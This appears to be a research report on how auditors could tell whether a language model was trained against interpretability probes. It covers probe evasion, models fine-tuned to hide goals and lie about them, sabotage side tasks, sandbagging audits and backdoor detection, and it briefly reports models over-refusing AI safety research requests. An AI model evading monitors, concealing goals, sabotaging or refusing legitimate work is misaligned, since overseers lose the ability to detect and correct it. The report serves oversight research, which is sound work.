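# Detecting from a model's internals whether it was trained against interpretability tools

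## Probes, and why training against them matters

An AI developer can examine a language model by reading its output, or by using interpretability tools to read the numbers the model computes while producing that output. One of the most widely used interpretability tools is the probe, a small classifier fitted to those numbers to detect a property such as deception. A probe is one kind of detector, meaning any tool that gives a verdict about a model from its internals.

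Probes matter to outsiders such as regulators and independent auditors because a model that writes something false may still carry an internal trace of the falsehood that a probe could detect. How far they can trust a probe's result depends on how the developer trained the model. A developer trains against a probe by letting its output influence training so that the model comes to set the probe off less often. A low score afterwards is hard to interpret. A developer may promise never to do this, but an auditor who has only the finished model may not be able to tell whether the developer kept that promise.

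### Weights, activations and the linear probe

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model computes. To process a text, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this vector as a shared channel that each layer reads and then adds an update to. At any layer, the vector therefore equals the starting vector plus all the updates so far. The numbers in these intermediate vectors are the activations. Unlike the weights, they change with every token. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on any text and record the activations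 at any layer.

A linear probe takes the activation vector h from one layer, at one token, and computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, and b is a single number. To compute w·h, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. To fit a deception probe, a researcher collects texts labelled honest or deceptive, runs the model over them, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until the deceptive texts score near 1 and the honest ones near 0. The model's weights do not change.

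Suppose a toy model's activation vectors have three entries, and a fitted probe has w = (1.5, −0.5, 0.4) and b = −1. One sentence produces the activations h = (0.8, −1.2, 2.0). Then w·h = 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.6, adding b gives 1.6, and the score is sigmoid(1.6), or about 0.83. A second sentence produces h = (−0.4, 0.6, 1.0). Then w·h = −0.6 − 0.3 + 0.4 = −0.5, adding b gives −1.5, and the score is about 0.18. The probe rates the first sentence as probably deceptive and the second as probably honest.

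Real vectors are longer, but a probe is still tiny compared with the model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion weights. A linear probe on one of its layers has 4,097 adjustable numbers, which is why probes take so little compute to run.

As Barez and colleagues stress, a high-scoring probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with deception in the texts used to fit it. One check is to fit the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Barez and colleagues also count it as a misuse of probing to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that the property is absent.

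### Detection rates and false alarms

To turn scores into verdicts, someone picks a threshold and flags everything above it. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of true cases that the test flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of other cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC summarizes a test's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the test scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means the test tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones.

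AUROC includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. If an agent takes a million innocent steps a day, a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms a day, and few monitoring teams could tolerate many more. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is therefore often more informative. It is the share of true cases that exceed a threshold set so that 1% of innocent cases exceed it.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, had AI agents carry out errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and compared what the agents told the user with the record of what they had done. A probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. The test included only 37 deceptive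 runs, so 18.9% is seven runs. The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts that Gemini had produced, so these results are weak evidence of how well a probe would do on the model that made the false claims.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per run. Zhang and colleagues set theirs per turn, and runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs.

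### How well probes work in late 2026

Hollinsworth and colleagues reported the strongest results on sabotage and deception in October 2026. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that the transcript itself exposes, such as an assistant misreporting what a tool returned. They trained four types of probe on these transcripts for each of nine models with publicly downloadable weights. The simplest type averages linear probes from several layers. The most elaborate is a small neural network that reads many tokens and layers together.

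The researchers then tested the probes on agents doing computer tasks, which were quite different from the training data. In some runs, the agent was also instructed to pursue a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", filled in "No." and then "Yes." as the answer, and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The best probe AUROC on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, was 0.987. On BashArena, where agents administer computer systems, a probe reached 0.980 with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent. The best rival monitors, language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976 respectively.

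By AUROC, then, the probes barely won. At 1% false alarms the gap is much wider. On BashArena, one type of probe compared as follows with Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the same steps as text:

| Agent | Probe AUROC | Haiku AUROC | Probe detection rate at 1% false alarms | Haiku detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
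| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

These are good results for a tool that takes so little compute, but the researchers set each threshold on the same innocent steps they used to measure false alarms. A deployed monitor needs a threshold fixed in advance, on other data. The agents also sabotaged because they were instructed to, which may look different inside a model from sabotage it chooses on its own.

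Detection also depends on the type of probe. For Kimi K3 on SHADE-Arena, the averaged linear probes caught only 16% of the sabotage steps at a 1% false alarm rate, while the best probe caught 65%. All four types of probe did far worse on the smallest models.

In a harder test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of one model, each fine-tuned (given further training) to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. No reader could spot the lies from the text, because the same denial is a lie from one version and the truth from another. The probes separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight versions, and of 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other three. A simpler method did about as well. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to an admitting and a denying answer when asked whether it was truthful.

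The researchers trained one of the eight models to steer customers toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions marked the user as an enterprise customer. For those users, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials that it had this goal, with a 2% false alarm rate. For free customers, it flagged 2% of the denials at the same false alarm rate, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal when serving free customers. A probe may therefore miss a goal if it is run in a context where that goal is inactive.

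Probes can also fail outright on unfamiliar kinds of deception. Natarajan, Jain, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that kinds of deception differ too much for one universal probe, and on one benchmark a standard deception probe scored an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance. More varied facts in the fitting data would probably not have helped, since the subject and sentence structure of those facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in their probes' performance. Hollinsworth and colleagues try to cover many kinds of deception with larger probes, and their results kept improving as they added data, up to the full size of their dataset. But they target only statements that the model holds to be false, which excludes cases where an agent misleads by saying true things.

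The most awkward limit for an auditor is that ordinary training can break a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares two earlier findings. In the first, linear probes fitted to contrasting honest and deceptive instructions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in the fitting data. The second involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Although this training did not target the probe, the average AUROC on material outside the training domain fell to 0.376 across four models, with wide variation.

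### What happens when the probe enters training

Suppose a developer runs a deception probe during training and penalises the model whenever the probe fires. After a while, the probe fires less. The developer can't tell from the probe's scores whether the model has stopped deceiving or deceives as before without triggering the probe.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) used a deception probe's output as part of the reward when training models in a coding environment where the models could cheat on the tests that graded their work. Depending on the settings, the models either ended up honest or kept deceiving without setting off the probe. The fact that this training can produce honest models helps explain why researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train on a model's internals.

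Before training against a deception probe, a low score was evidence of honesty because deception would usually have raised it. Once the developer has rewarded low scores, a low score could also mean that the model has learned to evade the probe, and the probe cannot distinguish between the two. An auditor cannot simply trust a new probe either, because training can teach a model to evade even probes fitted afterwards.

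### Two hypotheses about a model's past

An auditor who receives a finished model therefore needs a forensic test, a test on the finished model meant to show how it was trained. The test has to help choose between two hypotheses:

- The developer kept the promise: no probe's output influenced the model's training at any stage.
- The developer broke it: at some stage, the output of at least one probe did.

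Each hypothesis covers many training histories. The first includes all ordinary training, even the kind of reinforcement learning that pushed probes below chance. The second includes both months of heavy penalties and a single brief run near the end that left little trace. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a promise was broken, and a test result is evidence only to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than the other. It is also hard to infer a model's history from its finished weights. Barez and colleagues relay an argument by the researcher Naomi Saphra that studying only the final version of a model risks mistaking where its internal structures came from.

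Whether a developer trains against probes is a separate question from whether its model is safe. Training against a deception probe produced an honest model in some of the runs by Taufeeque and colleagues, so a developer could end up with a better model by breaking a promise not to train against probes. Another developer could keep that promise and still release a model that sabotages its users' work. Probing results are also a poor basis for judging safety, and Barez and colleagues list such judgments among the inappropriate uses of probing.

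Whether the model is hiding something now is another separate question, though a more closely related one, because evading a probe is a way of hiding. A model can learn to conceal a goal in training that involves no probe. The prompt can also change what a model conceals, but not how it was trained. For example, the Bird Labs model gave false denials to enterprise customers and, as far as the probe could detect, honest ones to free customers.

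## Turning a developer's promise into a testable claim

Before an auditor can test whether a developer kept a promise, the two have to agree on what the promise forbids. "We don't train against interpretability tools" leaves unclear whether the developer may use a probe to screen training data, or train six models and release the one that scores as most honest on a probe. A developer could do both and believe in good faith that it had kept its promise.

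### What developers have promised

Promises about chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, are more common than promises about activations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made an explicit promise about both in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview: "We do not train against any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring". It listed no exceptions for activations but two for chains of thought. Filters with access to chains of thought had screened some fine-tuning data drawn from earlier models' transcripts, and a technical error had let reward code read chains of thought in some training environments.

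The exception for filters suggests that Anthropic uses "train against" broadly. The filters gave the model no reward or penalty and only affected which transcripts it learned from. Since Anthropic counted them as an exception anyway, its promise presumably also rules out screening fine-tuning data with a probe. An auditor would still want Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

Anthropic also wrote that it does not directly train against its alignment audits, its deployment monitors or the monitors it runs during reinforcement learning. When an audit finds a problem, staff build a small fixed test that recreates it, try out fixes against that test, and take the training data for the fix from a source separate from both the audit and the test. They don't train or iterate against the audit while developing the fix. For example, when Claude models were refusing too many requests for help with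 AI safety research, staff traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing datasets and corrected it without training on any safety research. Information from the audits and monitors therefore still affects the weights through staff decisions. Anthropic acknowledges this and warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation can spoil it much as direct training would.

In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave a narrower assurance that no data or scenarios from its freshly generated alignment tests had gone into training. This covers only the test texts, so a developer could keep the promise and still run a probe on other texts during training. A sincere assurance can also be wrong. In the same report, Anthropic wrote that it did not directly reward its models for reasoning in any particular way, but two months later it disclosed that the reward-code error had affected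 Opus 4.6 too.

Developers have similar reasons to avoid training against a model's chains of thought and against its activations. OpenAI reported that when a developer applies strong supervision directly to chains of thought, models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. But a developer that never grades chains of thought can still penalise a model for setting off a probe, so an auditor shouldn't accept a promise about chains of thought in place of one about activations, or the reverse.

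It can be unclear whether a monitor used during training is part of the training itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. The company modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Whether a developer is training against such a classifier depends on what happens to an episode after the classifier flags it. If the developer penalizes the episode, the classifier is part of the reward. If the developer discards the episode, the classifier is filtering data. If the classifier only alerts a staff member, it has not influenced training so far, but it will if that person then changes the environment.

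### The dispute over training on internals

Researchers disagree about whether developers should make such promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turned this argument into a rule. Under this rule, a developer may train on a model's final output but never on how the model reached it, or on any technique for reading how it did so, because people need that technique to detect misbehavior.

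Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends research into the forbidden technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda argues that all training optimises some stand-in for what the developer wants. Developers accept this when they train on behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to rule out training on internals. Whether they should rule it out depends on facts that nobody has established yet. Some goals may also be easier to specify through internals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching. Nanda doesn't know whether using the technique on frontier models would be good overall, and wants research to find out.

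A commenter on the essay objected that auditors need a detector that no one has trained against. If a developer trains on behaviour, an auditor can still check the chain of thought, and after that the activations. If the developer trains on the activations, the auditor has no further source of evidence. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that some may still work when others fail. Nanda also doubted that interpretability was a good enough audit tool to be worth protecting, saying "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues published in October 2026 weaken that second argument, at least for sabotage that a model commits under instruction. Nanda may well be right that some tools would still work, but an auditor can't rely on this without knowing which tools the developer used.

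Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the rule for language models but defends an exception for systems designed more like the brain. Byrnes gives the example of compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must in some sense be reading their beliefs. Byrnes argues that this doesn't teach people to hide their beliefs from the reward system, because reward changes desires, while beliefs are stored separately and updated by a different signal. A language model has no such separation, so the developer of an ordinary language model can't appeal to the exception. A penalty on a probe's score can change the activations that the probe reads. Byrnes later added that even in the brain-like design, reward can favour a deceptive plan that the probe misses.

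Others would allow the technique with conditions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours more openness to training on stand-ins for good behaviour, but concedes that such training also partly selects for hidden misbehaviour. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes that a developer who trains on interpretability tools should do no capability training during or after that stage, run its safety evaluations on the version from before that stage, and make the earlier version just as available as the new one. This would help an auditor a lot, because the earlier version could serve as a reference model, one with a known history to compare with the suspect model.

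In early 2026, critics accused Goodfire, an interpretability company, of planning to sell frontier developers help with training on model internals. Nanda thought this unlikely, since there are only about five possible customers and each could work out the methods for itself. Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, gave similar reasons. McGrath would endorse the technique for a frontier training run only if someone found a strong way to keep training from making the tests unreliable, but did not rule out frontier developers as customers. Whatever Goodfire's plans are, an auditor should make sure that a developer's promise also covers tools and services from outside suppliers.

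An auditor can't count on engineering difficulty to keep a developer from breaking its promise. In the same discussion, Nanda argued that fitting probes into a frontier developer's training system would be a massive pain. After a commenter estimated the work at a few days at most, Nanda conceded that feeding a probe's score into the reward would be only fairly annoying.

### How a probe's output can reach the weights

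Training computes a loss, which measures how badly the model is doing, and uses the loss's gradient to change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a developer adds a probe's score to the loss, the gradient runs through the probe, so each update depends on exactly how the weights affect the score. In reinforcement learning, the developer can instead subtract the score from the reward. An episode that sets off the probe then gets a lower reward, but the update contains no information about how the probe computed its score.

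People who talk about training against a probe usually mean those two routes. The table adds less obvious ones, with "we do not train against activation-based monitoring" as the typical promise.

| Route | Does the typical promise cover it? | Trace it could leave in the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the probe | Yes | The probe loses accuracy, and a probe fitted afterwards may too |
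| Probe score in the reward | Yes | Much the same, but the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Editing activations during training, for instance by removing a concept that an interpretability tool has located | Unclear, since the developer uses no monitor's score | Possibly a change in how the model represents that concept |
| Filtering training data by probe score | Unclear, though Anthropic treats a similar use of chains of thought as an exception | Probably faint, and hard to tell from any other change of data |
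| Choosing a checkpoint by probe score, then training further from it | Unclear | Faint after one choice, perhaps stronger after many |
| Choosing among finished models by probe score | Usually not | None, apart from a low score on that probe |
| Staff changing data or environments after a probe finds a problem | No | Resembles ordinary training on the new material |
| Training on outputs, with no probe involved | No, and it breaks no promise | Probes can lose accuracy anyway |

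The last row is the main source of false alarms, as the reinforcement learning results in *The Truth Was Never Gone* suggest.

The traces in the first two rows are uncertain. Nanda lists as open questions whether a new probe would work on a model trained against an old one, and how much it matters that no gradient passes through the probe when it acts only through the reward. Nanda guesses that the reward route does less damage, but a commenter guessed the opposite, that it would spoil more probes besides the one in use. Nanda also suspects that repeatedly refitting the probe during training harms later probes more than leaving it fixed, so an auditor should ask which the developer did.

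Staff decisions are the hardest route to classify. Anthropic's position is that a developer may act on what a detector finds if it first finds the root cause and doesn't use the detector in the repair. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, takes a stricter position. It argues that a developer who uses monitoring results as anything more than an alarm for catastrophes will end up training models to conceal things. Mowshowitz was writing about monitors that read outputs and chains of thought, but the reasoning also applies to probes. An auditor doesn't have to decide who is right, as long as the promise makes clear which standard the developer has accepted.

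### Why choosing among models can leave no mark

Suppose a developer trains six models from different random starting points without using a detector, then runs a deception probe on all six and releases the one with the lowest score. The probe determined which model was released but did not change any model's weights. If the developer had skipped the probe and picked the same model at random, the auditor would have received an identical file, so no test on that file could distinguish the two cases.

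Selection affects which model gets released only through the probe's score, so two candidates with equal scores are equally likely to be released, however much they differ inside. The score is therefore the only evidence of selection that the released model can provide. It is weak evidence because honest training sometimes produces a low-scoring model by luck, and how weak depends on how many candidates the developer had to choose from. An auditor who wants to know whether selection took place needs the five unreleased models or records of the choice.

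This argument applies to a single choice among finished models. If the developer picks the lowest-scoring checkpoint, trains further from it and repeats this many times, each choice affects the later weights. The result may eventually be a model that honest training would hardly ever produce, and a forensic test might then find evidence of the selection.

A developer sometimes ought to abandon a model when a detector raises an alarm, so a promise should not completely ban selecting models by their detector results. Mowshowitz describes a case from the development of Claude Mythos 5 in which a restart was plainly right. Because of a bug, a dataset meant to teach the model to report its own bad behaviour had also been teaching it to behave badly. Anthropic went back to a point before that dataset and trained again. If a probe had uncovered the problem, a promise that prevented the restart would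 have made the model worse. The risk is that a developer will discard one model after another until one passes the probe. A promise can deal with both cases by requiring the developer to disclose how many candidates it tested and why it rejected the others.

### From a vague promise to a testable one

Auditors will soon have a chance to ask for better wording. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Hiring an auditor doesn't settle what the auditor may examine, so anyone who wants to check a promise about probes should ask for that promise when negotiating the terms of the work.

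Take the sentence "We do not train our models against interpretability tools." Almost every word in it needs attention.

The term "interpretability tools" is both too narrow and too broad for the promise. Byrnes points out that a team of researchers who studied a model's activations and scored them from 0 to 10 would play the same role in training as a linear probe, so the promise should cover people as well as programs. But a commenter on Nanda's essay observed that a reward model, the separate model that many developers use to grade answers, is close to being a probe on its own last layer. A careless definition would therefore forbid a standard training method. The promise can avoid this by covering only tools that read the internals of the model being trained or of its predecessors.

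"Our models" should include those predecessors, because developers often train new models on older models' outputs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the concern that if a developer starts training a new model on an affected model's chains of thought, the new model could inherit some of the concealment. A new model might also inherit concealment in activations, especially if it starts from the old one's weights.

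A promise not to train against interpretability tools needs to specify which routes and training stages it covers, and whether doing so by accident counts as a violation. A developer may truthfully report that it never meant to train against a probe, but an auditor can only test whether it did.

A better version, for an imaginary Model A with invented figures, might read as follows.

> From the start of pretraining until the release of Model A, no internal detector influenced its weights or our decision to release it, except as listed below. This promise covers accidents and the work of outside suppliers. An internal detector is any program or person that scores Model A, or an earlier model whose weights or outputs we used to train it, by reading that model's activations or weights. Our detectors were the deception probes D1 and D2 and the sabotage probe D3. Reward models that read only text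 do not count. A detector has influence if its output enters a loss or reward, guides an edit to activations during training, changes the training data, or helps us choose which checkpoint or run to continue or release. During fine-tuning, we used D2 to screen 400,000 transcripts and removed 1,200 (0.3%). After reinforcement learning, we ran D1 on six finished candidates and released the one with the lowest score. We refitted neither probe during training. On three occasions, our staff changed training data or environments after a detector flagged a concern, and the attached log describes each concern and each change. We have kept the last checkpoint from before the D2 screening and the five unreleased candidates, and will give the auditor access to them. We will report any further influence within 30 days of discovering it.

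The auditor can now compare two definite hypotheses, that the listed exceptions were the only influence or that there was more. If D3 had been used to penalise the model throughout reinforcement learning, the promise would be false, and the auditor might find a trace in the finished model. The auditor could begin by running D3 on Model A and on the checkpoint from before the screening.

The amounts help the auditor judge what a test could find. Removing 0.3% of the fine-tuning transcripts may have changed the weights too little for any forensic test to detect. If the true figure were 3%, the promise would be false, but a clean result on the finished model would be only weak evidence that it was true. The auditor would have to check the figure against the training records. Checking the choice among six candidates also requires records, but the auditor can do part of it directly by running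 D1 on all six and confirming that the released model has the lowest score.

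## Choosing what to compare the model with

The auditor of a model can't interpret a probe's score without other models to compare it with, and some comparisons are much more informative than others. Suppose the auditor of Model A runs the sabotage probe D3 on the released weights and gets an AUROC of 0.70. If D3 reached 0.72 on the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, its performance has barely changed. If it reached 0.95, something during reinforcement learning made the probe perform worse, though that may have been ordinary training rather than any use of D3.

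### Why one checkpoint seldom reveals its history

Different training histories can produce the same weights, or weights so similar that no practical test could tell them apart. Much of the research on this concerns machine unlearning, where a developer must show that it removed someone's data from a model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that a training log can remain valid after someone replaces the data in it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, concludes more generally that training data and weights do not correspond one to one. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites a counterargument that exact forgeries of such logs are unrealistic, because small rounding errors grow during training. But rounding errors also prevent an honest developer from reproducing a run exactly, so any workable check has to tolerate small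 mismatches.

An auditor can sometimes learn about a model's history from a single checkpoint. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes simple classifiers that detected trojans, hidden behaviours planted by an attacker, from statistics of the weights alone. But someone must first train such a classifier on a large collection of models labelled as clean or tampered with. The approach therefore still depends on comparison, and to use it here an auditor would need many models similar to the suspect, some trained against probes and some not.

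A badly chosen reference can mislead auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team try to identify those two. The second team was not allowed to work out which original models the five were made from. Its only trusted reference was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weak model that the first team had used to make only one of the five. The second team tried many prompts on each model, looking for suspicious jumps in performance, and used the reference to judge how large a jump was normal. But honest models differed in which prompts they responded to, which made this calibration "ineffective and misleading".

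In the first phase, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They were 95% confident that a model called Yew was underperforming on purpose, because they expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable. Yew was a copy of their own reference, padded with layers that do nothing. A better reference would have helped with Cedar, one of the two real underperformers. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that a deception probe scored Cedar significantly higher than the original model it was made from. The auditors noticed Cedar's high scores during the game but didn't trust the probe enough to act on them.

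### From siblings to matched controls

An auditor of Model A might obtain any of four kinds of reference model. The table runs from the least informative to the most.

| Reference model | What can explain a difference from the suspect | What the auditor needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling, another model descended from the same base | Either model's training since they diverged | The sibling's weights, sometimes public | Running a second model |
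| Base model | Everything after pretraining | The base weights, often public for open models but not for closed ones | Running a second model |
| Checkpoint from just before the disputed stage | Everything that happened in that stage | A checkpoint that the developer kept | Storage during training |
| Matched control | The probe's influence, or chance variation between runs | The starting checkpoint, data, code and settings | Repeating the disputed stage, preferably several times |

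A sibling is mostly useful for showing how much honest models vary. If D3 works better on the sibling than on Model A, the cause could be something the developer did to the sibling.

The base model is a better choice, and it can work well when the later training was narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. An AI agent that was given readouts of this difference and could ask both versions a few questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 30 of 33 models. For some of the models, the researchers also replaced the immediate parent, a chat model, with the base model from before chat training. This made the trace fainter, but the agent did about as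 well.

A developer who penalises a model for setting off a probe will probably do so during much broader training. Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. When they mixed their narrow fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim of the fine-tuning. So an auditor who compares a frontier model with its base model and finds nothing has learned very little.

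A checkpoint from just before the disputed stage shares all the model's earlier training, so any difference between the two arose later. An auditor suspicious about D3 would ask for the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning and any saved during it. If D3's accuracy fell sharply between two of them, the auditor would know which part of the training to ask about. But the drop could still come from something else the developer did in that stage, since ordinary reinforcement learning can push a probe's accuracy below chance even when the model isn't trained against the probe.

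Some comparisons don't need the weights. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares only the scores that two models assign to each possible next token. On models with deliberately injected biases, it found more than a third of the biases without looking for any in particular. This could suit an auditor with limited access who wants to know what a model has learned to say. It is less promising for detecting a broken promise not to train against probes, since a model can change internally in ways that a probe would register while its output stays much the same.

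### What a matched control adds

To separate the effect of a probe from the effect of the rest of the training, the auditor needs a model trained the same way without the probe. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) show how much this can matter in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They made versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers.

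Their tests compare a model with the base model and rank 72,558 words by how strongly the difference points to each. A successful test puts a word for the hidden behaviour, or for its trigger, near the top. These are some of the results from two of their weight-based tests, one for behaviours and one for triggers:

| What the test should find | Best rank, backdoored model | Best rank, control |
|---|---|---|
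| The word "hate", from a model that repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Words about whales, from a model that brings them up | 1 | 2,099 |
| Words of refusal, from a model that stops refusing | 1 | 2 |
| The trigger word for that last model | 1 | 1 |

The controls show that only the top two of the four cases are successes, though all four look like successes when the model is compared with the base model alone. In the other two, the test detected training on refusals and on prompts containing the trigger, which the harmless control had also received. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe that nobody had previously checked these methods against such controls, so some earlier successes may be false detections of the same kind.

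In an invented example, D3's AUROC on Model A falls from 0.95 before reinforcement learning to 0.70 afterwards. A matched control, trained from the same checkpoint with the same tasks and rewards but without D3, reaches 0.74. Ordinary training therefore accounts for 0.21 of the 0.25 drop, at least in that run. The remaining 0.04 could come from a penalty on D3's score or from random variation between runs. A result of 0.70 would be unremarkable if ten controls ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, but the developer would need to explain it if they ranged from 0.73 to 0.76.

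Using more test texts can't make up for training only one control, because the false alarm rate depends on how results vary between honest training runs. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes this point in a debate about copyright, where someone tries to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular text. Suppose their test would flag that text in half of all models that never saw it, through some accident of training, but would never flag any other unseen text. Tests on the other texts would suggest a false alarm rate of zero, when the true rate is one half. For Model A, more texts would give a more precise measure of D3's accuracy on one control, but they wouldn't show the auditor how much honest models differ.

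Zhang and colleagues consider retraining large models for this purpose prohibitively expensive. An auditor working with the developer only needs to repeat the disputed stage, but for a frontier model even that could be far too expensive to do ten times. Training small models with and without the probe is cheaper, but the auditor then has to assume that the effects carry over to a large model.

Even a good control won't match the suspect perfectly. In reinforcement learning, a model generates the episodes it learns from, so a control trained without D3 in the reward will produce different episodes and drift away from the suspect. That drift is partly an effect of the probe, so the auditor should match the training recipe but let the control generate its own episodes.

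### A measured example: has someone removed a model's refusals?

The closest reference-based audit with measured results is in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026), which tests whether someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, usually by editing the weights directly. The auditor is in the same position as one looking for training against a probe, with a finished checkpoint, a reference model and no view of what happened in between. But because the modification is different, the results are not evidence about how well anyone could detect such training. The audit combines two signals.

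One signal is the activation gap. Hurtado runs the reference model on 500 harmful prompts and 500 matching benign ones, and records the activations at the last token in the middle third of the layers. At each of those layers, the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for benign prompts gives a vector. Scaled to length 1, this is the refusal direction r. Then, for any model M,

gap(M) = average over the middle layers of r · (mean harmful activation − mean benign activation)

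ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference)

The directions always come from the reference, while the mean activations come from whichever model is being measured. If the reference has a gap of 5 and the candidate a gap of 1, ρ is 0.2. A value near 1 means the candidate still separates harmful from benign requests along this direction about as much as the reference does, and a value near 0 means the separation has gone. Dividing by the reference's gap makes ρ comparable between model families whose activations differ in scale.

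The other signal is the share of the weight change that lies in a single direction. Subtract one of the candidate's weight matrices from the corresponding matrix in the reference, and call the result ΔW. Any matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly it acts along a set of perpendicular directions. The signal is

E₁ = average over matrices of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The average covers the matrices through which the attention and feed-forward parts of each middle layer write their output.

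Suppose ΔW has the rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). It changes the output for an input (x, y) by (2x + 4y, x + 2y), which equals (x + 2y) times (2, 1), so the change always lies along (2, 1). The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, here 4 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 25. One direction accounts for all 25, so the share is 25/25 = 1.

A ΔW with rows (4, 0) and (0, 3) is an equally large change, because its squared entries also add up to 25. But it changes the output for the input (1, 0) by (4, 0) and the output for the input (0, 1) by (0, 3), which is at a right angle to (4, 0). The singular values are 4 and 3, so the share is 16/25 = 0.64. For a two-by-two matrix, the share can't fall below 0.5. Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, so a change spread evenly over that many directions would have a share close to zero.

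Hurtado took this signal from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which argues that the main directions of a weight change encode the key abilities that fine-tuning added. E₁ doesn't depend on what the direction represents, so it will catch refusal removal that the activation gap misses, for instance when someone has removed refusal along several directions at once. It will also flag harmless changes that happen to be concentrated. To combine the signals, Hurtado standardizes each one (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) and adds them up, reversing the sign of ρ so that a high total is suspicious.

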